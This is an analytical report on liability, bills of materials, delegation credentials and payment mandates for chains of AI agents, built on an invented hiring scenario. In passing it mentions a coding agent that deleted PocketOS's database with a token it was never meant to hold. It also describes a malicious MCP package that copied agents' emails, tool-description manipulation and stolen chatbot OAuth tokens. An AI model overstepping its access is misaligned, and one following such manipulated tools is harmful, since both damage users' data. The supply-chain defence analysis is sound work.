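The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, so it does not make volunteers liable for connector code they publish. A company that builds the code into a commercial product is liable for defects in the code, and an injured person can sue that company instead. If E charges for its hosted connector, it is acting commercially and cannot rely on the exclusion.

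Article 15 prevents a firm from excluding or limiting its liability to the injured person by contract. A $100 cap in the terms of service would not limit that person's claim, even if they had clicked "accept". Firms can still agree among themselves who ultimately bears the cost.

#### What the Directive leaves out

Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, or the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Compensation covers the resulting financial losses, and distress where national law allows it.

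An applicant rejected by a hiring agent has suffered none of the kinds of damage the Directive covers, unless the rejection caused a recognised psychological illness. Under Recital 24, purely financial loss, discrimination and privacy infringements do not trigger liability by themselves. The harms that hiring agents are most likely to cause fall outside the Directive, so applicants have to rely on data protection and discrimination law.

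### One fault, two victims

Suppose when the parent's personal assistant asks D's agent to check a babysitter, it also gives that agent access to the family's online storage so the agent can save the report there. A bug in D's agent deletes ten years of family photographs.

The parent has a good claim against D for the loss of the photographs, which are private data, because D's agent is itself defective software. Deleting thousands of files when it was supposed to save one is probably an obvious malfunction, so the court would presume the defect. Neither the assistant's terms nor D's can limit the claim. The amount may still be small, because under Recital 20 there is no material loss if the parent can restore the photographs from a backup at no cost, and sentimental value counts only where national law recognises it.

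Whether the assistant's maker is also liable depends on who controlled the connection to D. If the maker built D's agent into its product, it is jointly liable, which is important if D is insolvent or has no presence in the EU. If the assistant found D in an open registry, the maker could cite Recital 18, under which a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible. That rule suits a customer plugging in an unfamiliar device, but it fits an agent badly because the maker's own software selected D and connected to it. A court should treat that connection as the maker's doing, but the Directive does not settle the point. A narrower reading would let makers avoid liability by leaving supplier selection to the agent.

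The claim is harder if D's agent misses a real conviction for violence and the babysitter then injures the child. The injury is covered, and the babysitter's own wrongdoing does not reduce a manufacturer's liability. But under Recital 13 information is not a product, and in 2021 the Court of Justice held that printing dangerous health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. D would argue that it sold a report, which is information. The parent would reply that the fault lay in the software that searched for the conviction. The parent's argument seems better. It is weakest when D sells finished reports and gives customers no access to its agent, which is also when D is most clearly the deployer under the AI Act.

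Suppose the same bug deletes A's payroll records. A cannot claim under the Directive, because it is a company and uses the data for work. A freelancer could not claim either, despite being a natural person, because Recital 22 excludes data used for professional purposes even if the owner also uses it privately. PocketOS could not have claimed for the loss of its database if Railway had not recovered it.

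A therefore has to rely on its contracts, and terms like Anthropic's expressly exclude liability for lost data. National law may help a little, since English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable exclusion in a company's standard terms, and German courts review standard terms between businesses quite strictly. Otherwise, the parent could recover from D the full cost of restoring the photographs, while A, with a much larger loss from the same bug, might recover only the €30 it paid for the report, or nothing if B holds the contract with D.

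## The G7 minimum elements for an AI bill of materials

Anyone who wants to claim against the maker of a faulty component first has to know which components the product contained. In the hiring example, employer A has never heard of firm D, and the rejected applicant knows only A. A bill of materials, a list of a product's parts, would give them the names. In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries recommended what such a list should contain for an AI system.

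### Software bills of materials

Most programs include components that other people wrote, and those components have components of their own. When someone finds a security flaw in a popular one, every company that uses software has to work out whether it is affected. A company that has a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of components, for each product can search those lists for the flawed component. Otherwise it has to ask its suppliers or inspect the products.

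The bill of materials comes from manufacturing. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (Radanliev, Maple and colleagues, 2026) traces its move into software to a 2014 US bill proposing that federal agencies obtain a software bill of materials (SBOM) for all new software. An executive order in May 2021 called for guidance on giving SBOMs to purchasers, and that July a US Commerce Department agency published the first "minimum elements" for an SBOM.

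*2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) replaced that document on 29 July. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with agencies from 13 other countries. Nine of its 17 fields describe the bill of materials itself, including its author, date and digital signature. The other eight describe each component, including its name, version, producer and licence.

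Each component should also have a hash, a short code computed from its file. Any change to the file produces a different hash, so customers can check that they received the file the list describes. Only someone who has the file can compute its hash, so if the list's author does not have the file, the hash entry should read "unknown".

CISA also asks authors to produce a new list for every release and to include the components of each component. If information is missing, the author should state whether it is unknown or withheld. This is useful in a dispute because vendor B could not claim not to have known about something it had marked as withheld.

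An SBOM does not show whether a flaw in a component makes the product unsafe. Radanliev and colleagues cite an estimate that about 95% of the vulnerabilities in listed components are not exploitable in the finished product. Suppliers therefore issue separate notices about which flaws matter.

Software that runs on its vendor's servers, as B's hiring agent does, can change so often that a new list for every change might overwhelm both the vendor and the customer, as CISA acknowledges. CISA suggests that customers could retrieve snapshots through an API instead.

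### The seven clusters

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements* with the European Commission. It supplements the ordinary SBOM, because an AI system is also software. Its 50 fields fall into seven groups, which it calls clusters:

| Cluster | Fields | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who made the list, when and with which tool; the author's signature; which components include which |
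| System properties | 9 | The system's name, version, producer and components; how data moves between them; the intended use |
| Models | 13 | Each model's name, version, producer, hash, licence, training methods and known limitations |
| Datasets | 10 | Each dataset's origin, content, sensitivity, hash and licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software needed to run the system, and a link to a list of its hardware |
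| Security | 4 | Protective measures, certifications, security policy and known vulnerabilities |
| Performance indicators | 2 | Resistance to manipulation, and operating figures such as uptime |

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group describes the elements as "not mandatory" and says they create no requirements, standards or legislation. A can still ask for this information in its contract with B, and the EU AI Act already requires B to document some of it.

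The most important field for a chain of agents is "system data flow", in the system properties cluster. Its examples include the APIs of external services and "multi-agent communication protocols". B should therefore disclose that its agent sends applicants' data to lab C's model and to background-check agents over A2A. But the model and dataset clusters, which make up almost half the list, mostly concern facts that C knows and B does not.

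The working group considered a field for how much a system can decide by itself, but left it out. It accepted that the field would help assess the damage a compromised system could do, but explained that jurisdictions may handle autonomy differently, for instance through safety rules. This is a serious omission for agents, because a program that drafts rejection emails for a recruiter and a program that sends them could have identical entries in every field, unless the vendor mentioned the approval step under security measures.

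Friedman and Leiserson (2026) criticise the list on other grounds in *Driving AI Transparency*, a policy memo for the Institute for Security and Technology. Friedman previously led the US government's work on SBOMs. They argue that "not mandatory" elements can hardly serve as a minimum. This is unconvincing, since CISA's own minimum elements create no new requirements either. Their better objection is that fields such as "security controls" are open-ended, so two vendors could describe the same protection in different words and no program could reliably compare their answers.

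### SPDX and CycloneDX

The G7 list specifies what to record but not which file format to use. In ENISA's *SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026), a survey of 334 organisations by the EU's cybersecurity agency, the two most common formats were CycloneDX, used by 44% of respondents, and SPDX, used by 29%. Most of the rest used a proprietary format or no standard format.

SPDX (System Package Data Exchange) is a project of the Linux Foundation. Version 3.0, from 2024, divides the format into profiles for different purposes. Its AI profile has fields for a model's type, training, limitations, performance and safety risks. A companion profile describes datasets, and an SPDX file can link a model to its training data. The AI profile also has a field for whether the system can act without human involvement, similar to the one the G7 left out.

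CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. Since version 1.5, released in 2023, it has treated a machine-learning model as a type of component. A model's entry can include a model card, a structured description of the model's intended use, performance and limitations. CycloneDX can also list remote services, including each service's provider, its address and the kinds of data that pass through it. B would probably use this part most, because C, D and firm E all provide B with remote services.

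### A bill of materials for the hiring agent

A short version of B's list, with invented details, might look like this in January 2028:

| Entry | Value | Who can fill it in |
|---|---|---|
| Author and date | Vendor B, 10 January 2028, signed | B |
| System | Hiring agent, version 4.2 | B |
| Intended use | Ranking applicants and ordering background checks | B |
| Supporting software | 212 packages, each with a version and hash | B |
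| Language model | C's model, version of November 2027 | B, from C's documents |
| Hash of the model | Unknown | Only C |
| Training data | General description; individual datasets unknown | B in part, the rest only C |
| Connector | Open-source connector 2.1, hosted by E | B, but only E knows what its server really runs |
| Background checks | Any of six agents in a registry, over A2A | B |
| D's model, sources and rule for matching names | Unknown | Only D |
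| Agent that checked application 118 | No entry | Exists only while the agent runs |
| Details sent to that agent | No entry | Exist only while the agent runs |
| Court records that D's agent opened | No entry | Exist only while D's agent runs |

B can complete most of the rows about its own product, but almost all the facts that would explain the false conviction lie further down the chain. The list shows that D was one of six possible suppliers, but not that D checked this applicant, what B's agent told D, or how D matched the name.

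D could fill some of the gaps with its own list. CISA allows an author to link to a separate SBOM for a component instead of copying its contents, provided the recipient can open that SBOM. If D shares its list with B in confidence, A won't be able to open the link.

C is likely to leave gaps too. Friedman and Leiserson point out that many of the largest model companies treat their training data as a trade secret, so the information is missing for the models that most firms use. They would keep the fields and have authors record each gap explicitly, hoping that visible gaps will put pressure on suppliers. B has little power to make C disclose more, but a customer comparing two hiring agents could at least see which vendor knew less about its model.

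### What a list would have caught: postmark-mcp

Postmark sends emails for other companies' software. In 2025 someone copied the code of its official MCP server, which lets AI agents send email, and published the copy as "postmark-mcp" on npm, a public library of software packages. Postmark says it was not involved and had never published its MCP server there.

The first 15 versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's server, according to Koi, the security company that discovered it. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to 17 September 2025. When Koi contacted the developer, he did not reply but deleted the package from npm. Copies already installed kept leaking email.

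It is unclear how many people this affected. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that about 300 organisations were exposing between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. ThaiCERT reported just over 1,643 downloads in total. If that is right, the total was only slightly more than Koi's figure for one week, and Koi's guess about exposure is probably too high.

Suppose B had released its hiring agent early that September, using version 1.0.12 of this package to write to rejected applicants. B's list would have contained the correct name, version and licence, and a search for known problems would have found none. The only clue would have been the producer field, which would have named an individual developer instead of Postmark. A careful reviewer might have checked Postmark's website and noticed that the package was not official, but probably not with 212 packages to approve.

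The list would have become useful on 26 September, nine days after the malicious release. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, marks the package as malicious from version 1.0.16 onwards. A program can check a company's lists against such entries in seconds. Any firm with an accurate list could have found the package that day, even though it was no longer on npm.

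But the list also has to match what is running. Developers often configure an MCP server to download its newest version whenever it starts. B's agent could then have been running version 1.0.16 while B's list still showed 1.0.12, and B would have wrongly concluded from the comparison that its agent was unaffected. An outdated list is worse than none for a firm in that position, because it gives people a reason to stop checking which version is running.

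#### Pinning, hashes and signatures

With version pinning, B sets its software to use only version 1.0.12 until a person approves a change. This would have kept the malicious line out of B's product for as long as B stayed on that version. But B would also miss security fixes, and an engineer who approved the update without reading the code would have let the malicious line in.

A hash protects against a different attack, in which somebody replaces the file behind a version number that B already trusts. B's software would detect that the file no longer matched the hash and would not install it. The attacker here instead published a new version, which had its own valid hash.

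A digital signature shows who published a file and that nobody has altered it since. A signature would not have helped if B trusted the developer, who published both the good versions and the bad one. But B would have rejected the package from its first version if it had accepted only email tools signed by Postmark. The signature that CISA and the G7 ask for covers the list, not the components in it.

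None of these measures would have revealed the malicious line. Finding it required someone to compare the new code with the old or watch what the package did. Koi says its software flagged a change in behaviour. B's agent could not have noticed the extra recipient, because the package added it after the agent had handed over the email.

B could pin and hash postmark-mcp because it would have a copy of the file, but it has no copy of E's hosted connector or D's agent. E could add the same line to its server at any time, and every field B can check in its list would still be correct.

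### Lists for running agents

Several researchers have proposed longer lists that cover what an agent can do or what happens while it runs. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) outlines an "Agent Bill of Materials" that would add system prompts, the agent's starting memory and the MCP servers it connects to. Adding the prompts is sensible because, in the hiring example, B's instruction to treat any possible match as a conviction might have caused the rejection, and the G7 list has no field for it. So far the proposal is only a concept, and there is no software to produce the list.

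*MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) proposes recording how each tool appears to the agent, including its name, description, inputs and approval steps. An attacker who changes a tool's description can change the agent's behaviour without touching B's code. The record would expose such an attack, but it would not have exposed the postmark-mcp attack, where the only change was the hidden recipient.

#### What an agent may do

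*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) concentrates on authority. Its format records an agent's tools and permissions, how far it can act alone, which actions need approval, the scope of its login credentials, its memory, its logs and its rules for delegating to other agents. It links to an ordinary SBOM for everything else.

Dutta and Moharir filled in the format for 13 open-source agents, including AutoGPT and OpenHands, and tested it against 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories. Their format had the fields needed to notice every category of risk that applied, compared with 20.9% for an AI bill of materials and 10.5% for an SBOM. This result is less impressive because they chose both the categories and the fields. They also made 33 artificial changes to the agents' entries, such as removing an approval step or adding a tool, and their software identified the type of change every time. This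 second result is more practical, because A could compare entries in the same way to find out that B's latest update lets the agent send rejections without approval.

The format depends on people declaring permissions correctly. Someone at PocketOS honestly filling in "credential scope" would have left out the Railway token that the coding agent used, because nobody there had meant the agent to have it.

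#### Snapshots during a run

Radanliev and colleagues try to record what software does when it runs. Their system lists the program's components when a job starts, while it runs and just before it produces its results, then merges the three lists, so it captures components that the program loads partway through. The system also computes a single hash over the merged list, the program, its settings and its output, so that nobody can later attach the result to a different list.

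Three software modules do this work. Two are named MCP and A2A but are unrelated to the protocols in the hiring example. They are "agents" only in a limited sense, since they follow fixed rules and do not use a language model.

In tests on statistical jobs, such as anonymising data and fitting a regression, the system scored 98.6% for reproducibility, meaning repeated jobs gave matching results in a matching environment. The best of three older tools, ReproZip, scored 87.4%. The overall score also counted agreement about vulnerabilities, which the older tools do not assess. The gap was much smaller for reconstructing the software environment alone, at 100% against 94.7%. The new system used about 4% of the processor's capacity. When the researchers switched off the module that makes the first list, the share of components the system missed rose by 14%.

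These results show that a list can be kept up to date, with little overhead, while a program changes as it runs. They are much weaker evidence about a chain of agents, because every job ran in a controlled environment where the researchers could observe each component as it loaded. Radanliev and colleagues leave open how the method would work across organisations. B could adopt it for its own servers and link each shortlist to the exact software that produced it, but the snapshot would contain only an address and a reply for D.

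### Policy options and adoption

Friedman and Leiserson recommend combining two ways to make AI bills of materials common. One is to agree on a better list of minimum elements. They suggest that a government official convene industry, researchers and civil society, and publish the list within 540 days. Their draft offers 21 fields as a starting point, mostly covering the identity, source, licence and integrity of models and datasets. Within a further 180 days, government contracts for AI systems would have to require the list.

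The other is to require suppliers to keep an inventory now, in any form, and to answer customers' questions about it. The memo's model clause covers software, models, datasets, tools and services. This would help A sooner. On 26 September 2025, A could have asked B whether its product used postmark-mcp and expected a prompt answer. However, the inventory would stay with B, so A would have to trust B's answer.

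The clause may also miss some suppliers. It requires an inventory of components "incorporated into or configured as part of" the system, which might not describe an agent that B's software found during a task. A later sentence mentions components the system "relied upon", which describes D well. A customer that wants to know about suppliers like D should use "relied upon" in both places.

Friedman and Leiserson also explain why either approach could fail alone. Without a customer demanding a list, experts may debate its ideal contents for years. If governments require a list before anyone has agreed on its contents, each customer will ask for something different, and vendors will probably oppose the idea.

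Law has already increased demand for ordinary SBOMs. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from December 2027, will require manufacturers to make one for every product with digital elements that they sell in the EU. The SBOM must cover at least the top-level components, but manufacturers only have to show it to the authorities, not to customers. In ENISA's survey, 43% of respondents said the Act had significantly accelerated their spending on SBOM tools. The Act may not apply to B, because it mainly covers devices and installed software, and B sells access to a program on its own servers.

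Of the organisations ENISA surveyed at the end of 2025, 44% were running pilots or using SBOMs to a limited extent, 25% had adopted them broadly and 9% had a mature, automated process. These figures probably overstate adoption in general, because about two-thirds of the respondents had more than 250 employees and over 80% said the Act affected them directly. The most common obstacle, which 62% named, was making the lists complete.

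There is less evidence on bills of materials for AI. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an OWASP tool to generate one for each of 97,940 models on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, based on the model's public page. Each model had more than 100 downloads. Every bill of materials had the required structure, but the fields about limitations, safety risks, responsible use and environmental impact were often weak or empty.

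A tool can only copy what a model's publisher has written, so this finding mainly reflects how well publishers document their models. Generating the file is easier than filling it with useful information. A regulator who required only a valid AI bill of materials could receive nearly a hundred thousand of them and learn little about the risks.

The study does not cover commercial models like C's or show how many vendors give such lists to their customers. Friedman and Leiserson offer only anecdotes about this, reporting that several companies sell tools for making the lists and that more than one major contractor claims to produce them internally.

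### What a bill of materials proves about responsibility

A list can help establish who was involved. If A receives B's list, A can name the six possible background-check firms to the applicant, who can then ask each firm what data it holds. Without the list, A would depend on B to name the firms after a dispute had begun, when B has a reason to be slow.

A list can also show what a firm should have known. If B's list contained version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp and B was still using it in November 2025, B would struggle to call the leak unforeseeable, because the warning had been public for two months. Under Reed and colleagues' criteria, the list and the warning are evidence about B's knowledge and its capacity to prevent the harm.

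If a contract includes the list, A may not need to prove fault. Friedman and Leiserson note that a difference between the list and the product can itself be a breach of contract. A would still have to show a loss to recover much money, and terms like those of Grok Bot would limit the claim. The signature on the list would stop B from denying that it made the list, but would not prove that the list was accurate.

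But being on the list is weak evidence of having done anything wrong. E's connector appears on it whether or not E supplied the wrong date of birth, and the list would be the same if B, C or D had made the error. In the PocketOS case, even a perfect list, naming Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 and Railway with the right versions, would not have helped settle the dispute over the deletion.

The G7 fields also don't identify the person or program that decided to use a component, though they identify the component's producer and the author of the list. This can matter under the AI Act, because the bill of materials could be identical whether A's engineers connect an agent that B never planned for or A picks the same agent from B's menu. A may become a provider in the first case, but probably not in the second.

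This would be easy to fix for choices that people make. B could add a field for who approved each component and when, information its change records probably already contain. The field would distinguish an agent that A's engineers connected from one that A picked in B's menu. It would not work for D, because B's agent chose D during the task, and B could at most enter who approved the registry.

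## Credentials that record on whose behalf an agent acts

A delegation credential is a signed token that identifies whom an agent acts for and limits what the agent may do. Because software issues it while the task is running, it can show that firm D in the hiring example checked this applicant for employer A, which vendor B's bill of materials cannot show.

### Passwords and shared keys

Many agents work without a delegation credential. Suppose A's recruiter gives B's agent the recruiter's password for the applicant database. The database log then shows the recruiter opening 200 files in a minute, and the database supplier cannot tell the agent from the person. If B uses one key for all its customers, D knows that B sent a request but not which employer wants the check.

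*Back to the Future*, a 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says password sharing is common and warns that it creates gaps in accountability. Fixed keys have a similar problem because anyone who obtains one can use it, and many give access to everything a service offers. PocketOS's over-broad Railway token carried the same risk. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it.

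B's agent could write A's name in its request, but so could anyone else's software, so D needs a signature it can check. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) likewise points out that anyone's software could put an AI system's name in a request.

### How token exchange works

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard for giving one service limited access to another, for example to let a calendar app read a traveller's bookings from an airline. The traveller approves the request, and an authorization server issues a token to the app, which never sees the traveller's password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how a program can trade a token it holds for one that suits the next service.

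The new token can work by impersonation or by delegation. An impersonation token identifies only the recruiter, so D cannot distinguish B's agent from A's employee. A delegation token identifies both the recruiter and the agent, so D can see that the agent is acting for the recruiter.

With delegation, the hiring example would run like this:

1. The recruiter logs in to A's authorization server and receives a token. Its "may_act" entry names B's agent as allowed to act for the recruiter.
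2. B's agent sends the server this token and a second one that identifies the agent itself. It asks for a token to use at D.
3. The server checks both tokens against A's policy. It then issues a token with the recruiter as the subject and B's agent as the current actor.
4. B's agent presents that token to D's agent, which needs to search a paid court-records service. D's agent makes the same kind of exchange, using the token from B's agent and one of its own.

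The token that D's agent then shows the records service might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.employer-a.example",
  "aud": "https://court-records.example",
  "exp": 1831457100,
  "sub": "recruiter@employer-a.example",
  "scope": "convictions:read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://agent.firm-d.example",
    "act": {
      "sub": "https://agent.vendor-b.example"
    }
  }
}
```

The first three lines give the server that issued the token, the service that should accept it, and its expiry time in seconds since 1970 (10:05 UTC on 14 January 2028). The first "sub" is the recruiter, on whose behalf the agents are acting. The outer "act" identifies D's agent, the current actor, and the "act" nested inside it identifies B's agent, which acted earlier. A longer chain would add more layers, with the earliest actor innermost.

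#### Why earlier actors do not count

Under the standard, the records service must consider only the top-level entries and the current actor when deciding whether to grant access. Jones and colleagues call earlier actors "informational only".

This rule makes practical sense. If the records service admitted any request with B in its history, every firm that B's agent called could use B's access rights. The service also has no direct proof that B took part, because the authorization server typically signs the whole token and B does not sign its own entry.

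The rule also prevents the records service from using the history to refuse a request. If the service has banned B for misuse, it may not reject D's request just because B's agent appears in the nested entry. The authorization server can stop B instead by declining to issue the token.

The history is still useful after something goes wrong, because it puts A's recruiter, B and D in one signed record, which none of the contracts or component lists in the example does. But the standard does not guarantee this record, since each authorization server decides whether to include the actors.

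#### Whose server issues the token

The worked token assumes that A's server handles both exchanges, but A has never heard of D, so its server has no obvious reason to trust D's token. If D used its own authorization server instead, the records service would have to decide whether to accept D's claims about a recruiter at another company. Jones and colleagues leave such trust arrangements to whoever implements the standard.

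This is a known gap. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) argues that existing mechanisms suit a single trust domain and a small number of handovers. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) adds that the standard has no common rules for preserving and validating the history over several exchanges. D's server could therefore leave B out of the history, and the records service might never detect the omission.

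If A's server approved every handover, A would learn D's name before D received the applicant's details, and could object. A would also find it harder to argue that it never decided to use D's agent, which is its best argument against being that agent's deployer under the EU AI Act. An automatic approval under a general rule is weaker evidence of a decision than a recruiter's click, but it would still be some evidence, because A would have written the rule.

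### Narrowing the scope at each hop

An agent should pass on only the authority that the next agent needs. For one applicant, the limits could shrink like this:

| Who holds the token | Where it works | What it permits | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's agent | A's applicant database | Read the 200 applications for the payroll job | One hour |
| B's agent | D's agent | Order one criminal record check, on application 118 | Ten minutes |
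| D's agent | Court-records service | Search convictions for one name and date of birth | One minute |

Asking for one broad token would be simpler but riskier. Under the standard, a token grants every requested scope at every requested service. If B's agent asks for "read" and "send" at both the applicant database and an email service, it gets four rights, although it only needs to read from the database and send from the email service.

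Jones and colleagues suggest restricting tokens' scope and lifetime, but they do not require each new token to be narrower than the last. Short lifetimes matter because an exchange does not tie the new token to the old one, so if the recruiter withdraws permission, D's token may keep working until it expires. NIST points to a newer specification, Transaction Tokens, which is meant to reduce authority as it passes along a chain.

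Checking that authority has shrunk is also hard. The rule would be that the actions permitted at each hop include all those permitted at the next, but each service defines its own scopes. A program cannot determine whether "convictions:read" at the records service falls within "check:criminal" at D unless somebody has defined how the two relate.

A narrowly scoped token also doesn't stop an agent from disclosing data. B's agent could still send an applicant's home address to a people-search website that anyone can search without a token. And D's agent could stay within every limit in the table and still match the wrong person's conviction to the applicant.

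### Research proposals for agents' credentials

#### Signed delegation

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose credentials that would let any outside service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and what that person has allowed. They build on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth 2.0 for logging people in, and combine three tokens. The first is the ordinary login token that identifies the user. The second describes the agent and can include its limitations. The third is a delegation token, signed by the user, which refers to the other two and sets the scope and expiry of the delegation.

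An agent's description can matter as much as its permissions. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials. The agent can read only text, but the portal treats it like a doctor and gives it a specialist's video assessment. The agent produces a diagnosis without the video, and the doctor overlooks the standard caveat. With information about the agent's limits, the portal could have requested that a person review the video.

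They also propose a way to compare scopes. A user describes the limits in ordinary language, a language model translates them into formal rules, and the user checks the rules before conventional software enforces them. When one agent delegates to another, the second replies with its own formal reading of the limits, which the first agent or the user approves. D's agent might reply that it will search convictions for one person and keep no copy. Afterwards it would provide a receipt listing the sources it opened.

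That receipt would help the rejected applicant more than anything in the token, because it could show which court file D's agent used. South and colleagues did not test how reliably models perform the translation step, and they acknowledge that users may miss errors and attackers may trick the model into writing rules that are too generous. They also see a legal benefit. Agency law can bind a principal to acts that only looked authorised, and a token would let the other side check whether they were. This might disadvantage a careless principal, since a signed token with a broad scope is strong evidence that the act was authorised.

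#### An identifier for each running agent

Chan and colleagues propose giving an ID to each running instance of an AI system, such as one chat session. They compare this ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one plane and can be used to look up its maintenance history. An instance's ID would link to documentation about the system, a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created that instance or were created by it.

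In one scenario from Chan and colleagues, a user's agent creates several subagents at different AI companies to make scam calls. The phone company records each subagent's ID, and police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that police might do the same with internet addresses, though more slowly, and that a scammer could run agents without IDs.

In the hiring example, an ID would record which instance of which agent handled application 118, a row that B's bill of materials has to leave empty. But Chan and colleagues leave chains of deployers to later work, and they use "deployer" to mean the organisation that runs an AI system for its users. By that definition, B is the deployer of the hiring agent and A is its user, whereas under the EU AI Act A is the deployer. A regulator who relied on an ID's "deployer" field could therefore go to the wrong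 firm.

### The state of the standards in late 2026

No common standard yet covers a chain like the one from A to D. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues) proposed a NIST project on the subject. The proposal received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In mid-November the project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still inviting comments. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, had published a summary of the responses but no project description.

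The IETF, by contrast, has too many proposals. Its *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026) cover a meeting of the OAuth working group on 1 June. George Fletcher, who had used the AI model Claude to search for proposals, reported 32 drafts on agents and delegation in six months. Bjorn Hjelm complained that he saw many solutions but no agreement on the problem. Fletcher argued that agents need a more capable way to express delegation than "sub" and "act", and called audit a gap. Dick Hardt, who is developing a rival protocol, AAuth, thought OAuth lacked the right foundation.

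*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026), by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, whose employers include Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Okta, is one of the more conservative drafts. It applies existing standards to agents and defines no new protocol. By September, the IETF group that works on identities for software had adopted the draft. The group will now develop the text, but adoption does not make it a standard.

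The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, has a community group on identity for AI. On 6 March, the group's threat-modelling team submitted the foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) to a separate NIST inquiry into the security of agents. NIST recommends the foundation's AuthZEN specification as a common way for software to query a separate policy service about whether to allow an action. B's agent could use it to check with A's policy service before each handover, but only if A and B had both built the connection.

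For now, B can give its agent a separate identity, short-lived tokens and narrow scopes, because standards for these exist. But B cannot assume that D, chosen from a registry that afternoon, will correctly interpret or preserve the history in B's token.

### Google's signed payment mandates

Payments are simpler, because the parties mostly need to agree on an item and a price. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed documents called mandates to record what a buyer authorised. *Agentic Payment Protocol* specifies version 0.2 of AP2, which the payments company Eco dates to April 2026.

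Suppose a customer asks a shopping agent to buy a child's car seat. If the customer is present, the purchase goes as follows:

1. The shop sends the agent a signed checkout with the item and the price.
2. The agent passes it to a "trusted surface", a screen that conventional software controls, not a language model.
3. The customer reads the checkout there and signs a Checkout Mandate, which authorises the purchase, and a Payment Mandate, which authorises the payment. A hash of the checkout ties both to that exact purchase.
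4. The company that holds the customer's card details checks the Payment Mandate and releases a payment credential.
5. The shop checks the Checkout Mandate, takes the payment and returns a receipt. The payment processor issues another.

If the customer won't be present for the purchase, they sign "open" mandates in advance with limits such as "one car seat, at most €150". The mandates contain the agent's public key, so only an agent with the matching private key can use them. When the agent finds a seat, it signs the final mandates itself, and the shop and payment companies check that the purchase fits the limits.

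#### Which disputes the mandates settle

Anyone judging a dispute can recompute the hash to check that the mandates and receipts belong together. AP2 supplies this evidence but leaves the rules for resolving disputes to others.

| Dispute | What the signed records establish | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The shop charged more than the customer approved | The price in the approved checkout | Very little |
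| The agent failed to mention a delivery charge | The charge was in the checkout the customer signed | Whether the screen displayed it clearly |
| The agent bought a seat for the wrong age | The customer's limits, and that the seat met them | Whether the agent's maker should pay |
| The seat never arrived | What the shop agreed to sell | Whether the shop delivered it |
| Somebody else used the customer's phone | The signature is valid | Who signed |

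The improvement is clearest for the delivery charge. The customer sees the total signed by the shop, so the agent cannot leave anything out of it.

The wrong car seat is a harder case. If the customer told the agent that the child was two, but the open mandate contained only the product type and the price, a seat for newborns satisfies the mandate. The shop has done nothing wrong and the payment is valid. PayPal, which supports the protocol, says that accountability under AP2 rests with real-world parties "such as the user, merchant or the issuer" and not the agent. Those examples leave out the agent's maker, whose software made the mistake. The mandate does not include a conversation log, which could show what the customer asked for.

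AP2 also has a possible weakness when the customer is away. An agent must not reuse an open mandate until it receives a rejection for the previous attempt, but this rule applies to the agent, which the specification treats as a potential attacker. Two shops that receive the same mandate at once may not know about each other. *Provable Authority* (2026) cites a proposal by Lan and colleagues to make each mandate usable only once and tie it to the circumstances of the purchase. The paper's own protocol would also check an agent's spending limits against the same company records that govern human staff.

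In the hiring example, a mandate could show that A or B had authorised a €30 payment to D, but not whether D's report was accurate. Version 0.2 also leaves out delegation from one shopping agent to another, so a purchase that passes through several agents has the same gap as token exchange between companies.

### The Salesloft Drift token theft

A genuine credential can still mislead people about who used it. The software company Salesloft sells Drift, an AI chatbot for business websites. Its customers approved OAuth tokens to connect Drift to their Salesforce accounts, which store sales and support records.

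Intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole those tokens, according to the law firm McDermott's client alert, *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. From 8 to 18 August, they used the tokens to copy large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts, without needing to exploit any flaw in Salesforce. CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations* reports that up to 700 customers were affected.

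Paganini (2025), in *UNC6395 targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth token theft campaign*, reports that the stolen data led the thieves to more credentials, specifically keys for Amazon's cloud and tokens for the data company Snowflake. On 20 August Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift, which would cancel the old tokens, but did not tell them the tokens had been stolen. Google's security researchers made the theft public on 26 August (Krebs on Security, 2025).

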